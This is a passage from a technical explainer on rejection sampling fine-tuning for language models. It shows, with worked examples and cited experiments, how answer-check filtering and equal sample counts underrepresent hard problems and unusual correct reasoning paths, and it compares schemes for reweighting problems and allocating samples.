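# Rejection sampling fine-tuning: how filtering model-generated solutions skews the training data and loses correct but unusual reasoning

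## What rejection sampling fine-tuning is

Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a language model on solutions that a language model wrote. Developers have a model write several solutions to each problem in a set, discard those that fail a check, and train a model on the rest. They use RFT mainly for mathematics, programming and other work in which a program can test the result. The method is appealing because developers need only problems and a way to recognise right answers, so nobody has to write worked solutions by hand.

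The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding some draws so that the rest follow the distribution one wants. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, traces the idea to John von Neumann in 1951. In RFT, the easy distribution is what the model tends to write, and the draws that are kept are the solutions that pass the check. The procedure cannot add solutions that the model never writes.

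A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws the next one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so every run gives the same solution. At 1, it uses the computed probabilities unchanged, and values in between shift the draw towards the likelier tokens. One different token early on can change the rest of a solution, so repeated runs at a temperature above zero yield different reasoning paths, the written steps from the problem to its final answer.

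### Sampling, filtering and training

The procedure starts by drawing K solutions to each problem, and K varies widely. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that K was typically between 10 and 30 for Meta's Llama 3 models. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew up to 100 solutions at a temperature of 0.7 in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, and Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 at a temperature of 1 in *Is it RL or Data?*. Sampling accounts for much of the compute. Patel points out that drawing ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts takes a million generations to obtain 100,000 training examples.

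Next comes the filter. Where a problem has a known answer, developers usually rely on an answer check, a rule-based program that extracts the final answer from the text and compares it with a reference answer. Where it has none, they can use a reward model, a second model trained to give each solution a score. (A process reward model scores each step.)

Suppose a model is asked how much a family of two adults and three children pays for train tickets if an adult ticket costs 24 euros and a child's ticket costs half as much. The reference answer is 84. The model writes four solutions, and the answer check extracts the last number written in digits from each.

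| | Sampled solution | Correct? | Number the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two adults pay 2 × 24 = 48. Three children pay 3 × 12 = 36. Together that is 48 + 36 = 84. | Yes | 84 | Kept |
| B | Two children cost as much as one adult, so three children count as 1.5 adults. The family pays for 3.5 adults: 3.5 × 24 = 84. | Yes | 84 | Kept |
| C | Two adults pay 48 and three children pay 36, so the family pays eighty-four euros. | Yes | 36 | Discarded |
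| D | There are five people, and 5 × 24 = 120. | No | 120 | Discarded |

Solutions A and C use the same method and differ only in wording, while B takes another approach. The acceptance rate, the share of a problem's samples that pass the filter, is two in four, although three of the four are correct. Solution C is a false rejection, a correct solution that the filter discards. The opposite error, a false acceptance, would occur if the model added 24 and 60 for no good reason and got 84. The rule in the example is cruder than most, but it has a precedent in Chaudhry's check, which looks first for a line that states the answer, then for a boxed expression, and if it finds neither, takes the last integer anywhere in the text.

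An answer check can keep every solution that passes, so an easy problem may contribute dozens of examples and a hard one none. The dataset's coverage is the share of problems with at least one accepted solution. A reward model typically picks only the best of the K samples for each problem. Easy problems then contribute no more examples than hard ones, but the best sample for a hard problem may still be poor. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) treats both forms as one algorithm, because under a right-or-wrong reward the top-scoring samples are the correct ones.

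Training on the kept solutions works like any other supervised fine-tuning: it adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives the tokens of the example text a higher probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives a formula for the quantity that RFT maximises, which in compact notation is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\;s\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,c(s)\cdot\ell_\theta(s)\,\big]$$

Here *q* is a problem and *s* is a solution written by the sampling model, π_old. The factor *c*(*s*) is 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_θ(*s*) is the log probability that the model in training gives to each token of *s*, averaged over the tokens. A discarded solution contributes zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Because the formula averages over samples from π_old, a correct solution counts in proportion to how often that model writes it, unless repeats are removed.

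Developers may then repeat the process, sampling from the newly trained model. Each pass of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning is called a round. Some teams continue training the latest model in each round, while others restart training from the original model and use the latest one only to generate samples.

### Learning from one's own samples or from another model's

Training a model on its own samples is called self-training, and training it on samples from a stronger model is called distillation. Both can use the same filter, but self-training can only increase the frequency of what the model already produces occasionally, while distillation can introduce methods that the model would almost never have found by itself.

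Yuan and colleagues tried both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored 35.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on human-written solutions. Adding its own accepted samples to the training data raised the score to 41.7%, and adding samples pooled from several LLaMA models, some of them larger, raised it to 49.3%. The model that generates the samples doesn't have to be stronger in every respect than the model trained on them. A model with 33 billion parameters gained nothing from its own samples (54.6% before, 54.5% after) but improved when trained on samples from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

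### How RFT differs from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model also writes solutions that are then scored, but it learns from the failures too. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, each solution's advantage is the difference between its reward and the mean reward of all solutions sampled for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. For the ticket problem, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B get an advantage of +1 while C and D get −1. Training then raises the probability of A and B and lowers that of C and D.

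Although Solution C is correct, RFT leaves it out of the training data, and GRPO trains the model away from it. Much of the research on faulty checks concerns reinforcement learning, and the harm it measures may differ in size under RFT. GRPO also gets no training signal from a problem whose samples all succeed or all fail, while in RFT a problem that is always solved yields the most accepted solutions.

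The other difference is when the samples are drawn. Reinforcement learning updates the model after each batch and draws the next batch from the updated model, whereas RFT gathers a whole dataset before training. In Chaudhry's experiment, the GRPO runs sampled from a newly updated model at each of 300 steps, while single-round RFT took every sample from the original base model.

How much this matters depends on the set-up. Xiong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on accepted samples only, drawing new ones at every iteration. It averaged 52.3% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for GRPO and 23.6% for the starting model. A variant that corrected for samples going stale between updates reached 56.1%. Chaudhry found a much wider gap between RFT and GRPO on a synthetic counting task. On 73 problems that the base model sometimes solved, GRPO brought test accuracy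 to 77.8%, while single-round RFT ended at 66.9%, about the same as the base model's 67.3%. Three rounds of RFT with resampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap with GRPO.

One possible explanation for these results is that training on accepted samples works best when the samples come from a recent version of the model. The results do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning from failures, because GRPO still refreshed its samples a hundred times as often as the three-round version. Chaudhry's evidence also covers only one task and one 4-billion-parameter model.

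### Accuracy over several attempts

Accuracy on one attempt hides part of what filtering does to a model. The usual complement is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. If a model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. A problem with a success rate of 5% has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. The gap between the two is the room in which self-training works: the model can produce a correct solution, but seldom does.

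The gap between pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) and pass@k (the share solved at least once in *k* attempts) can be large. Chaudhry's base model was right in 42.5% of single samples but solved 98 of 100 test problems when given 64 attempts. GRPO raised single-sample accuracy to between 70% and 77%, while the 64-attempt figure stayed at about 96%, so the model mainly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) used repeated rounds of filtered self-training on mathematics and code. It reported large gains in pass@1 but cautioned that these may not close the gap to pass@k when *k* is large.

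### From STaR to the pipelines of 2026

This line of work begins with *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, solve each problem once by greedy decoding. *STaR* kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process, using the improved model to generate the next solutions. The loop stalled once the model solved no new problems, because failed problems added no training examples. To fix this, *STaR* gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for the reasoning, and deleted the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about thirty times larger.

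In 2023 several groups developed versions that used many samples. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, kept the response that a reward model scored highest. They wanted a simpler substitute for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that typically holds four models in memory at once. Their method needs only one at a time. Yuan and colleagues filtered solutions to mathematics problems by checking their answers, and kept one reasoning path for each distinct list of equations. *LLM-Personalize* (2024) describes ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues, as a loop with a "grow" step that samples and an "improve" step that filters and trains.

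Meta used the method at scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company relied on rejection sampling alone for the early versions and later added PPO. It generated samples only with the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller models on them, which is a form of distillation. One early version improved overall but got worse at composing rhymes.

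*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning, where it is now often placed. After the first stage, DeepSeek sampled several solutions per problem, kept the correct ones, and applied some filters for readability. That yielded about 600,000 reasoning examples. The company added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned its base model on the whole set, and started the second stage from the resulting model. It also trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, so all seven models were fine-tuned on data with the same gaps.

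Tencent follows the same order in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical agents. After the first reinforcement learning stage, the model writes four solutions per query. Tencent keeps a solution only if its final answer reaches a threshold score and a language model judges its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. It also favours queries on which the retained solutions agree, which probably skews the data toward easier queries. Tencent then trains a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on the remaining examples, about a million, arguing that further training of the reinforcement-learned model would carry over its narrow distribution.

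RFT is also used to train agents that use tools. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains a weather-reporting agent with several recipes, including RFT followed by reinforcement learning. It keeps at most two successful runs per question, so that repeated successes do not dominate, and prefers runs with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. *WEFT* (2026) describes a distillation version in which a teacher model works through a chain of small tasks. If one task fails, the system restores the state before it and resamples only that task, since rejecting the whole run would waste the parts that had succeeded. These details are useful because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the choice of prompts, reward model and sequence is poorly documented.

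### Two kinds of loss

Filtering leaves hard problems underrepresented in the training data. Of the 100 problems in Chaudhry's mixed training set, 34 were hard, meaning the base model had solved them at most once in eight tries. Of 19,200 samples, 7,961 remained after the answer check and the removal of exact duplicates. Only 595 of those, about 7%, came from hard problems, and five problems contributed none of the remaining samples.

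Correct paths also drop out of problems that stay in the training data. In the ticket example, the check rejected solution C. Solution B passed, but the model had to generate it first. An unusual path is a correct one that the model writes with low probability. If B is such a path and appears, say, once in a hundred samples, a batch of four will contain it about 4% of the time. A problem can have dozens of accepted solutions that all do the same arithmetic in the same order.

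## Calculating what one round of filtering does to the training data

A solution's weight is the probability that the model writes it multiplied by the probability that the filter accepts it. Its share of the filtered dataset is proportional to this weight.

### The acceptance-weight formula

In this section, *x* is a problem, *y* is a reasoning path, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the sampling model produces that path, and *a*(*x*,*y*) is the probability that the filter accepts it. For a single solution, a rule-based check gives an *a* of 0 or 1. *a* can be between 0 and 1 if the filter is random, or if *y* stands for a group of solutions (such as all those that use one method) and the check wrongly rejects some of them.

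With *K* samples per problem, the expected number of accepted copies of *y* is *K* · π(*y*|*x*) · *a*(*x*,*y*). Adding this up over all paths gives *K* · *A*(*x*), where

$$A(x)=\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,a(x,y)$$

is the problem's acceptance rate. In a large dataset, the share taken up by path *y* for problem *x* is therefore close to

$$\frac{A(x)}{\sum_{x'}A(x')}\;\times\;\frac{\pi(y|x)\,a(x,y)}{A(x)}$$

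The first fraction is the problem's share of the data. It produces the imbalance across problems, because a problem that the model solves three times as often gets three times as many examples. The second fraction, written *q*(*y*|*x*), is the path's share of the accepted solutions to its problem, and it describes the imbalance within a problem. One fraction can change without changing the other. For example, giving hard problems more weight doesn't increase a rare method's share of the accepted solutions to an easy problem.

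If the check makes no mistakes, *q* is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the probability of each correct one multiplied by 1/*A*(*x*). Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that, of all distributions that always give a correct answer, this one is closest to the original model. They measure the distance between distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard choice. Here it equals −log *A*(*x*), which is 0.1 for a problem with an acceptance rate of 0.9 and 4.6 for one with a rate of 0.01. Filtering therefore changes the distribution little on easy problems and a lot on hard ones, but the hard ones supply few examples from which to learn the change.

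### Three problems of unequal difficulty

Suppose a model has acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 on three problems, and a developer draws 16 samples for each.

| Problem | Acceptance rate | Expected accepted samples | Share of the data | Chance of no accepted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 14.4 | 74% | Practically zero |
| Medium | 0.3 | 4.8 | 25% | 0.3% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1% | 85% |

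The last column is (1 − *A*)^16, the probability that all 16 samples fail. The 1% in the bottom row is an average over many such problems. 85% of these hard problems are missing from the training data, and nearly all the others contribute one solution.

Drawing more samples only partly fixes this. With 160 samples per problem, the chance that the hard problem is missing from the data falls from 85% to 20%, but its expected share stays at 1% because the other two problems also get ten times as many examples. *Beyond Human Data* kept at most ten solutions per problem. Applied to the 16 samples here, that cap changes the shares to about 67%, 32% and 1%. The cap removes examples of the easy problem, but the hard problem is still missing if none of its samples are correct.

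Problems like the third are common in practice. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on a collection of mathematics problems. The model solved 26.5% of them in one attempt and 81.3% in at least one of 256 attempts, so its success rate was low but above zero on a large part of the set. In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) also conclude from the formula that the accepted samples lean towards easy problems if every problem gets the same number of samples. They propose giving some problems more samples than others.

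### Two methods for one problem

For example, a model might solve a single problem by a common method in 58% of its samples and by an unusual but correct method in 2%, and get the other 40% wrong. A perfect check removes the wrong samples, and the ratio between the two methods stays at 29 to 1. The unusual method's share rises slightly, from 2% of all samples to 3.3% of the accepted ones.

A perfect filter with unlimited samples therefore does not disfavour unusual paths. With 16 samples, however, the probability that the unusual method never appears is 0.98^16, or 72%. The expected counts (9.28 common solutions and 0.32 unusual ones) are still 29 to 1, so finite sampling does not change the average, but it spreads the loss unevenly across problems. Out of 1,000 problems like this one, about 720 lose their unusual method entirely, while the other 280 or so usually keep one example each. The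 harm probably depends on whether the unusual methods are related. If the same technique solves many of the problems, the model can still learn it from those that kept it, but a method that works on only one problem has no other examples to learn from if it is lost there.

A check that makes mistakes can change the odds of common to unusual solutions. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of the common solutions and 50% of the unusual ones, perhaps because the unusual method tends to end in an answer written in a different form. The weights become 0.58 × 0.95 = 0.551 and 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and the odds rise to 55 to 1. More sampling does not help, since the expected ratio is the same for 16 samples as for 16,000. The odds rise because the errors are uneven. If the check wrongly rejected half of both kinds, the odds would stay at 29 to 1, although the chance of missing the unusual method in 16 samples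 would still go up, to 85%. The false rejection rate is therefore little use for judging which methods are lost unless it is measured separately for each method.

Selecting by score can do more damage than either. If a reward model ranks every common solution slightly above every unusual one, and both above the wrong ones, a developer who keeps only the top-scoring sample will keep an unusual solution only when the batch contains no common one. An unusual solution is then kept in about 0.55% of batches with four samples per problem, and in about one in two million batches with 16. A random choice among the correct solutions would have picked an unusual one about once in thirty times. Real reward models are less consistent than this, but whenever the scores favour one method, drawing more samples increases that method's share of the solutions kept.

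The sampling settings also matter, because π in the formula is the distribution the developer actually samples from. *Beyond Human Data* sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If a single token determines which of the two methods the model uses, a temperature of 0.7 raises the odds from 29 to 1 to about 123 to 1 before any filtering. A method that starts with a token outside the top 40 cannot appear.

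Filtering can also increase the share of a rare method if that method is more reliable. Suppose the model tries one approach in 98% of its samples and gets it right half the time, and tries another in 2% and always gets it right. After filtering, the second approach makes up 3.9% of the accepted solutions, which is nearly double its original share but still small. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies imitating successful attempts in general, of which RFT is one case, and gives an example with two options in which a single step brings almost no improvement.

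Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether training a model to match the filtered distribution preserves variety. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and evaluated it on 200 unseen theorems. A variant of GRPO raised the share of theorems proved in one attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%, but lowered the share proved at least once in 256 attempts from 86.5% to 81.0%. One of their own methods, which targets the filtered distribution and penalises the model more for missing parts of it, reached 88.5% in 256 attempts. They conclude that the loss of variety comes from the way reinforcement learning approximates the filtered distribution, not from filtering. The result fits the calculation above, but the gain over the starting model is four theorems, and the method draws fresh samples throughout training. RFT targets the same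 distribution but trains on a fixed pool of samples, so it can overfit to that pool.

### Pooling the samples or weighting problems equally

If a developer pools every accepted solution into one training set, each problem counts in proportion to its acceptance rate. Xiong and colleagues write the RFT objective this way, as a sum over all accepted samples. The developer can instead divide each solution's weight by the number of accepted solutions to its problem, so that every solved problem counts once. Keeping one randomly chosen correct solution per problem has the same effect on average.

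The two weightings pull the model in different directions, and a short derivation shows how. Let π_θ be the model in training and *A*_θ(*x*) its acceptance rate on problem *x*. With pooling, the expected gradient (the direction in which training moves the parameters) is the average over problems of

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y|x)\,a(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

At the start of training, π_θ and π_old are the same model. Since π ∇log π = ∇π, the sum then equals the gradient of *A*_θ(*x*). Equal weighting divides it by the acceptance rate, and ∇*A*/*A* is the gradient of log *A*. So

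$$\text{pooled: }\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla A_\theta(x)\big]\qquad\quad \text{equal weight: }\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla\log A_\theta(x)\big]$$

Pooling follows the gradient of the average acceptance rate, and equal weighting follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the acceptance rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives both results in a common framework. A rise from 0.90 to 0.91 on an easy problem adds as much to the average acceptance rate as a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard one. But the logarithm rises by 0.011 in the first case and by 0.69 in the second, about sixty times as much.

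Both results assume that training adds up the log probabilities of a solution's tokens. The DeepSeekMath formula averages them instead, which gives each token of a long solution less weight than each token of a short one. The results are also exact only for the first update, because afterwards the samples come from an earlier version of the model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on filtered samples still maximises a lower bound on the average reward, which here is the acceptance rate. The proof uses the inequality *u* ≥ 1 + log *u*, where *u* is a solution's new probability divided by its old one. The two sides are equal when *u* is 1, so the bound is exact at the start and loosens as the model changes.

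Equal weighting also follows from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. Here the developer has the problem and the answer but not the reasoning between them. The expectation step computes *q*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each reasoning path given that the answer is correct. The maximisation step trains the model on paths weighted by these probabilities. Because these probabilities sum to 1 for every problem, hard and easy problems carry the same weight.

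Papers that start from EM do not always keep this property. Yao and colleagues keep it by averaging over the accepted solutions to each problem before averaging over problems. *Beyond Human Data* omits the division by the acceptance rate from its training formula and so pools the samples, up to its cap. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, describe STaR as a biased form of EM that gives hard problems too little weight whenever its hints fail to produce a solution. Their own method stores one correct path for each question and trains on it again whenever a new attempt fails. A question that the model has solved once therefore continues to count, but at an acceptance rate of 0.01, a stored path is reused for about a hundred attempts on average before a new one replaces it.

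### What equal weighting achieves with few samples

Equal weighting can only act on problems that have at least one accepted solution. With *K* samples, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − *A*)^*K*, so the factor on ∇*A* is not 1/*A* but

$$\frac{1-(1-A)^K}{A}$$

With 16 samples, this is 15 for the hard problem in the first example, whereas the full logarithm would give 100. The next table shows each problem's share of the training weight in a large set with equal numbers of the three kinds of problem.

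| Acceptance rate | Pooled | Equal weight, 16 samples | Equal weight, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 74% | 47% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 46% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 7% | 33% |

With 16 samples, equal weighting nearly removes the gap between the easy and medium problems, but it brings the hard ones only a fifth of the way to an even share. Xiong, Ye and colleagues describe the same limit in reinforcement learning, where a problem whose samples all fail has an estimated success rate of zero and produces no gradient for a multiplier to increase. Without outside help, the only remedy is to draw more samples.

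*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) relates the two weightings to pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The gradient of log *A* is an infinite sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, with the gradient of pass@*k* weighted by 1/*k*. Pooling follows only the first term, while equal weighting with *K* samples follows the first *K* terms. Under equal weighting, drawing more samples therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise, because it adds terms that reward rare successes.

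Tajwar and colleagues then compared the objectives in reinforcement learning, where one baseline, RLOO, corresponds to pooling. They trained a model with about 3 million parameters to find its way through mazes. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than equal weighting with 4, whether the test allowed one attempt or many. On GSM8K, they trained a 360-million-parameter language model for 50 passes over the same problems. The baselines peaked after about ten passes. Equal weighting learned more slowly but overtook them at around thirty passes, and it was the only method whose pass@k consistently exceeded the starting model's. With Qwen models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they mainly compared equal weighting with GRPO, whose weights lie between those of pooling and equal weighting for hard problems but rise again for very easy ones. Equal weighting had higher pass@k than both GRPO and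 the starting model in seven of eight comparisons.

These differences are substantial, but none of the experiments used a fixed, filtered dataset for training. In reinforcement learning, a problem that has no correct solution in one batch may get one in the next. In single-round RFT, that problem is permanently left out of the training data, so the advantage of equal weighting could well be smaller.

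There are also theoretical reasons not to treat the logarithm as the right objective. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the plain acceptance rate. A model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum under both, so the choice affects only the path training takes and the outcome for models that cannot solve every problem. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, places the two in a continuous family in which a problem's weight is *A* raised to the power −γ. Pooling is γ = 0, equal weighting is γ = 1, and higher values favour hard problems even more. In his analysis, no value is best in general, because the best γ depends on how the developer will measure success, how readily each problem's acceptance rate responds to training, and noise.

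Equal weighting adds noise to a filtered dataset because a problem with one accepted solution counts as much as a problem with fourteen, so that one solution carries fourteen times the weight of each of the others. It is also more likely to be faulty. If 0.5% of samples on every problem reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, they make up about 0.6% of accepted solutions on a problem that the model solves properly 90% of the time, but a third on a problem that it solves properly 1% of the time. Pooling gives these faulty solutions little influence because it gives hard problems little influence, while equal weighting raises the weight of good and faulty solutions alike. A developer who uses equal weighting to help hard problems therefore needs a stricter check on those problems.

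## Choosing how many samples each problem gets

Developers usually draw the same number of samples for every problem, and the acceptance-weight formula predicts that this will make hard problems scarce in the training data. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this scarcity in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset of synthetic mathematics solutions. Part of the dataset consists of new GPT-3.5 solutions to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems that people have sorted into five difficulty levels. Level 5, the hardest, has the most problems, but 51.1% of them had no accepted solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the samples.

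Coverage of the whole MATH training set was 82.8%, but the easier levels raise this average and obscure the gap between them and the harder ones. Tong and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran plain RFT with samples from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. The table gives the coverage at each level. Its last row shows their own method, which makes more attempts at harder problems.

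| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Plain RFT | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, compared self-generated training data with the original solutions to the same problem sets. The self-generated data contained a smaller share of hard problems. Its solutions were shorter, most often around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity, meaning that a language model (here Llama 3 8B) could predict the text more easily. The smaller share of hard problems clearly comes from sampling and filtering, but the other two differences may not, because models may write shorter and more predictable solutions even without filtering.

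Leaving unsolved problems out of the training data affects accuracy. When Ding and colleagues drew only one or two samples per problem, three of their four models performed worse after self-training than after ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions. Adding the reference solution for each unsolved problem improved results at every sample count they tried.

### A target for accepted solutions

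DART-Math replaces the fixed number of attempts with a target number of accepted solutions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample solutions to each problem, check the answers, and compute the problem's failure rate, which is the share of its samples with a wrong answer.
2. Set the target. The uniform rule asks for 40 accepted solutions to every problem. The proportional rule makes the target proportional to the failure rate, with 192 for the hardest problems and at least one for the easiest.
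3. Keep sampling until the problem reaches its target. The samples from the first step count towards it.
4. Stop at a fixed cap on attempts, and keep whatever the check has accepted by then.

Under the proportional rule, a Level 5 problem had 107 accepted solutions on average, a Level 1 problem had 14, and a GSM8K problem had about 8. Tong and colleagues sampled at an unusually high temperature of 1.6 because they found that raising the temperature produced correct answers to more problems sooner, until the output became nonsense at about 1.7.

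They then trained four models on about 590,000 examples from each rule and compared them with plain RFT on a same-sized dataset. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Plain RFT | Uniform rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

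The two weaker models gained 3 to 4.5 points, and the two stronger ones about 1 point or less. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, and would gain more from new problems than from new solutions to old ones. But the proportional rule lowered accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

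Coverage alone does not explain the gains. When Tong and colleagues adjusted the plain RFT data so that each hard problem had at least one accepted solution, accuracy on MATH improved little. Coverage helped more with easy problems. A small dataset built with the proportional rule had no solutions for some of them, and adding one for each raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points. A model apparently needs many examples to learn from hard problems but very few to keep its skill on easy ones.

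The choice of rule also affects which solution methods survive. Suppose one in thirty accepted solutions to a problem uses an unusual method. A set of 40 accepted solutions will include that method 74% of the time, but a set of 8 will include it only 24% of the time. The proportional rule therefore makes unusual methods more likely to survive for hard problems and less likely to survive for easy ones. Tong and colleagues did not measure this effect.

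Generating the extra solutions takes a lot of compute. With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, about 5 million samples brought over 90% of problems to the uniform target. The proportional rule needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million samples to reach the same share. For the final datasets, Tong and colleagues continued until more than 95% of problems had reached their targets, which took about 150 million samples and 160 GPU-days on Nvidia A100 chips. They think stopping at 85% or 90% might have lowered accuracy only slightly, but they did not test this.

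Several models trained on the same data, so the compute used for sampling could be spread across them. A self-training model needs fresh samples in every round, so it would need that compute each time. The comparison with plain RFT also controls for dataset size but not for the number of samples drawn. It does not show whether spending the same compute on new problems would have achieved more.

### Dividing a fixed budget

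With a fixed sampling budget, making the dataset more even across problems also makes it smaller. We can see this by dividing 48 samples in three different ways among the three problems from the previous section, which have acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01.

| Attempts per problem | Easy, medium, hard | Expected accepted solutions | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16, 16, 16 | 14.4, 4.8, 0.16 | 19.4 |
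| Proportional to 1/√*A* | 3.9, 6.8, 37.3 | 3.5, 2.0, 0.37 | 5.9 |
| Proportional to 1/*A* | 0.5, 1.5, 46 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.46 | 1.4 |

Full equality costs more than nine-tenths of the accepted solutions. The square-root rule in the middle row is a compromise, and Yao and colleagues derive it from the goal of reducing noise. Their method, GVM-RAFT, weights all problems equally. With *n* attempts, problem *i* has about *nA* accepted solutions to average over, so it adds at most *G*²/(*nA*) to the variance of the gradient, where *G* measures the size of the gradient from one accepted solution. Minimising the sum of these terms for a fixed total number of samples gives

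$$n_i\;\propto\;\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{A_i}}$$

Without a limit, this rule would pour samples into problems that the model cannot solve or that have a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which changes the formula to

$$n_i\;\propto\;\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{A_i+\alpha A_i^{\,1-\beta}}}$$

where α and β are settings, with β at least 2. If β is 2 and all gradients are the same size, the number of attempts peaks at an acceptance rate of √α and drops to zero for problems that the model never solves.

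Yao and colleagues tested the method on a version of RFT that draws new samples throughout training. It raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model barely changed, going from 49.06% to 49.13%. As with DART-Math, the stronger model gained less. The smaller model also learned two to four times faster, measured in update steps.

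#### Concentrating on borderline problems

In *HS-STAR*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the extra samples on problems of medium difficulty. In a pilot experiment, they drew 100 samples for each problem and called a problem borderline if the model solved it between 12.5% and 87.5% of the time. Training on only the borderline problems worked slightly better than training on all the problems.

A hundred samples per problem is too many for routine use, so the full method draws three and combines their accuracy with scores from a process reward model. The scores are needed because three samples say little: a problem that the model solves 20% of the time fails all three about half the time. The method then gives the rest of the budget, which averages eight samples per problem, to the problems that look borderline. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three rounds of training, average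 accuracy on seven benchmarks depended heavily on where the extra samples went:

| Extra samples go to | Accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|
| No reallocation | 45.7% |
| Easiest problems only | 44.2% |
| Hardest problems only | 42.2% |
| Borderline and hardest | 46.0% |
| Borderline only | 47.5% |

Xiong, Xu and colleagues trained these models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) rather than RFT. DPO trains a model to prefer a correct solution over a wrong one to the same problem. A problem that the model always solves has no wrong solution to form a pair, so easy problems contribute less under DPO than under RFT. The poor result for the hardest problems is more likely to apply to RFT, because a problem without a correct solution contributes nothing under either method.

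That result seems to contradict DART-Math, where extra effort on the hardest problems helped. The budgets probably explain much of the difference. The chance that attempt *n* + 1 at a problem produces its first accepted solution is

$$A(1-A)^n$$

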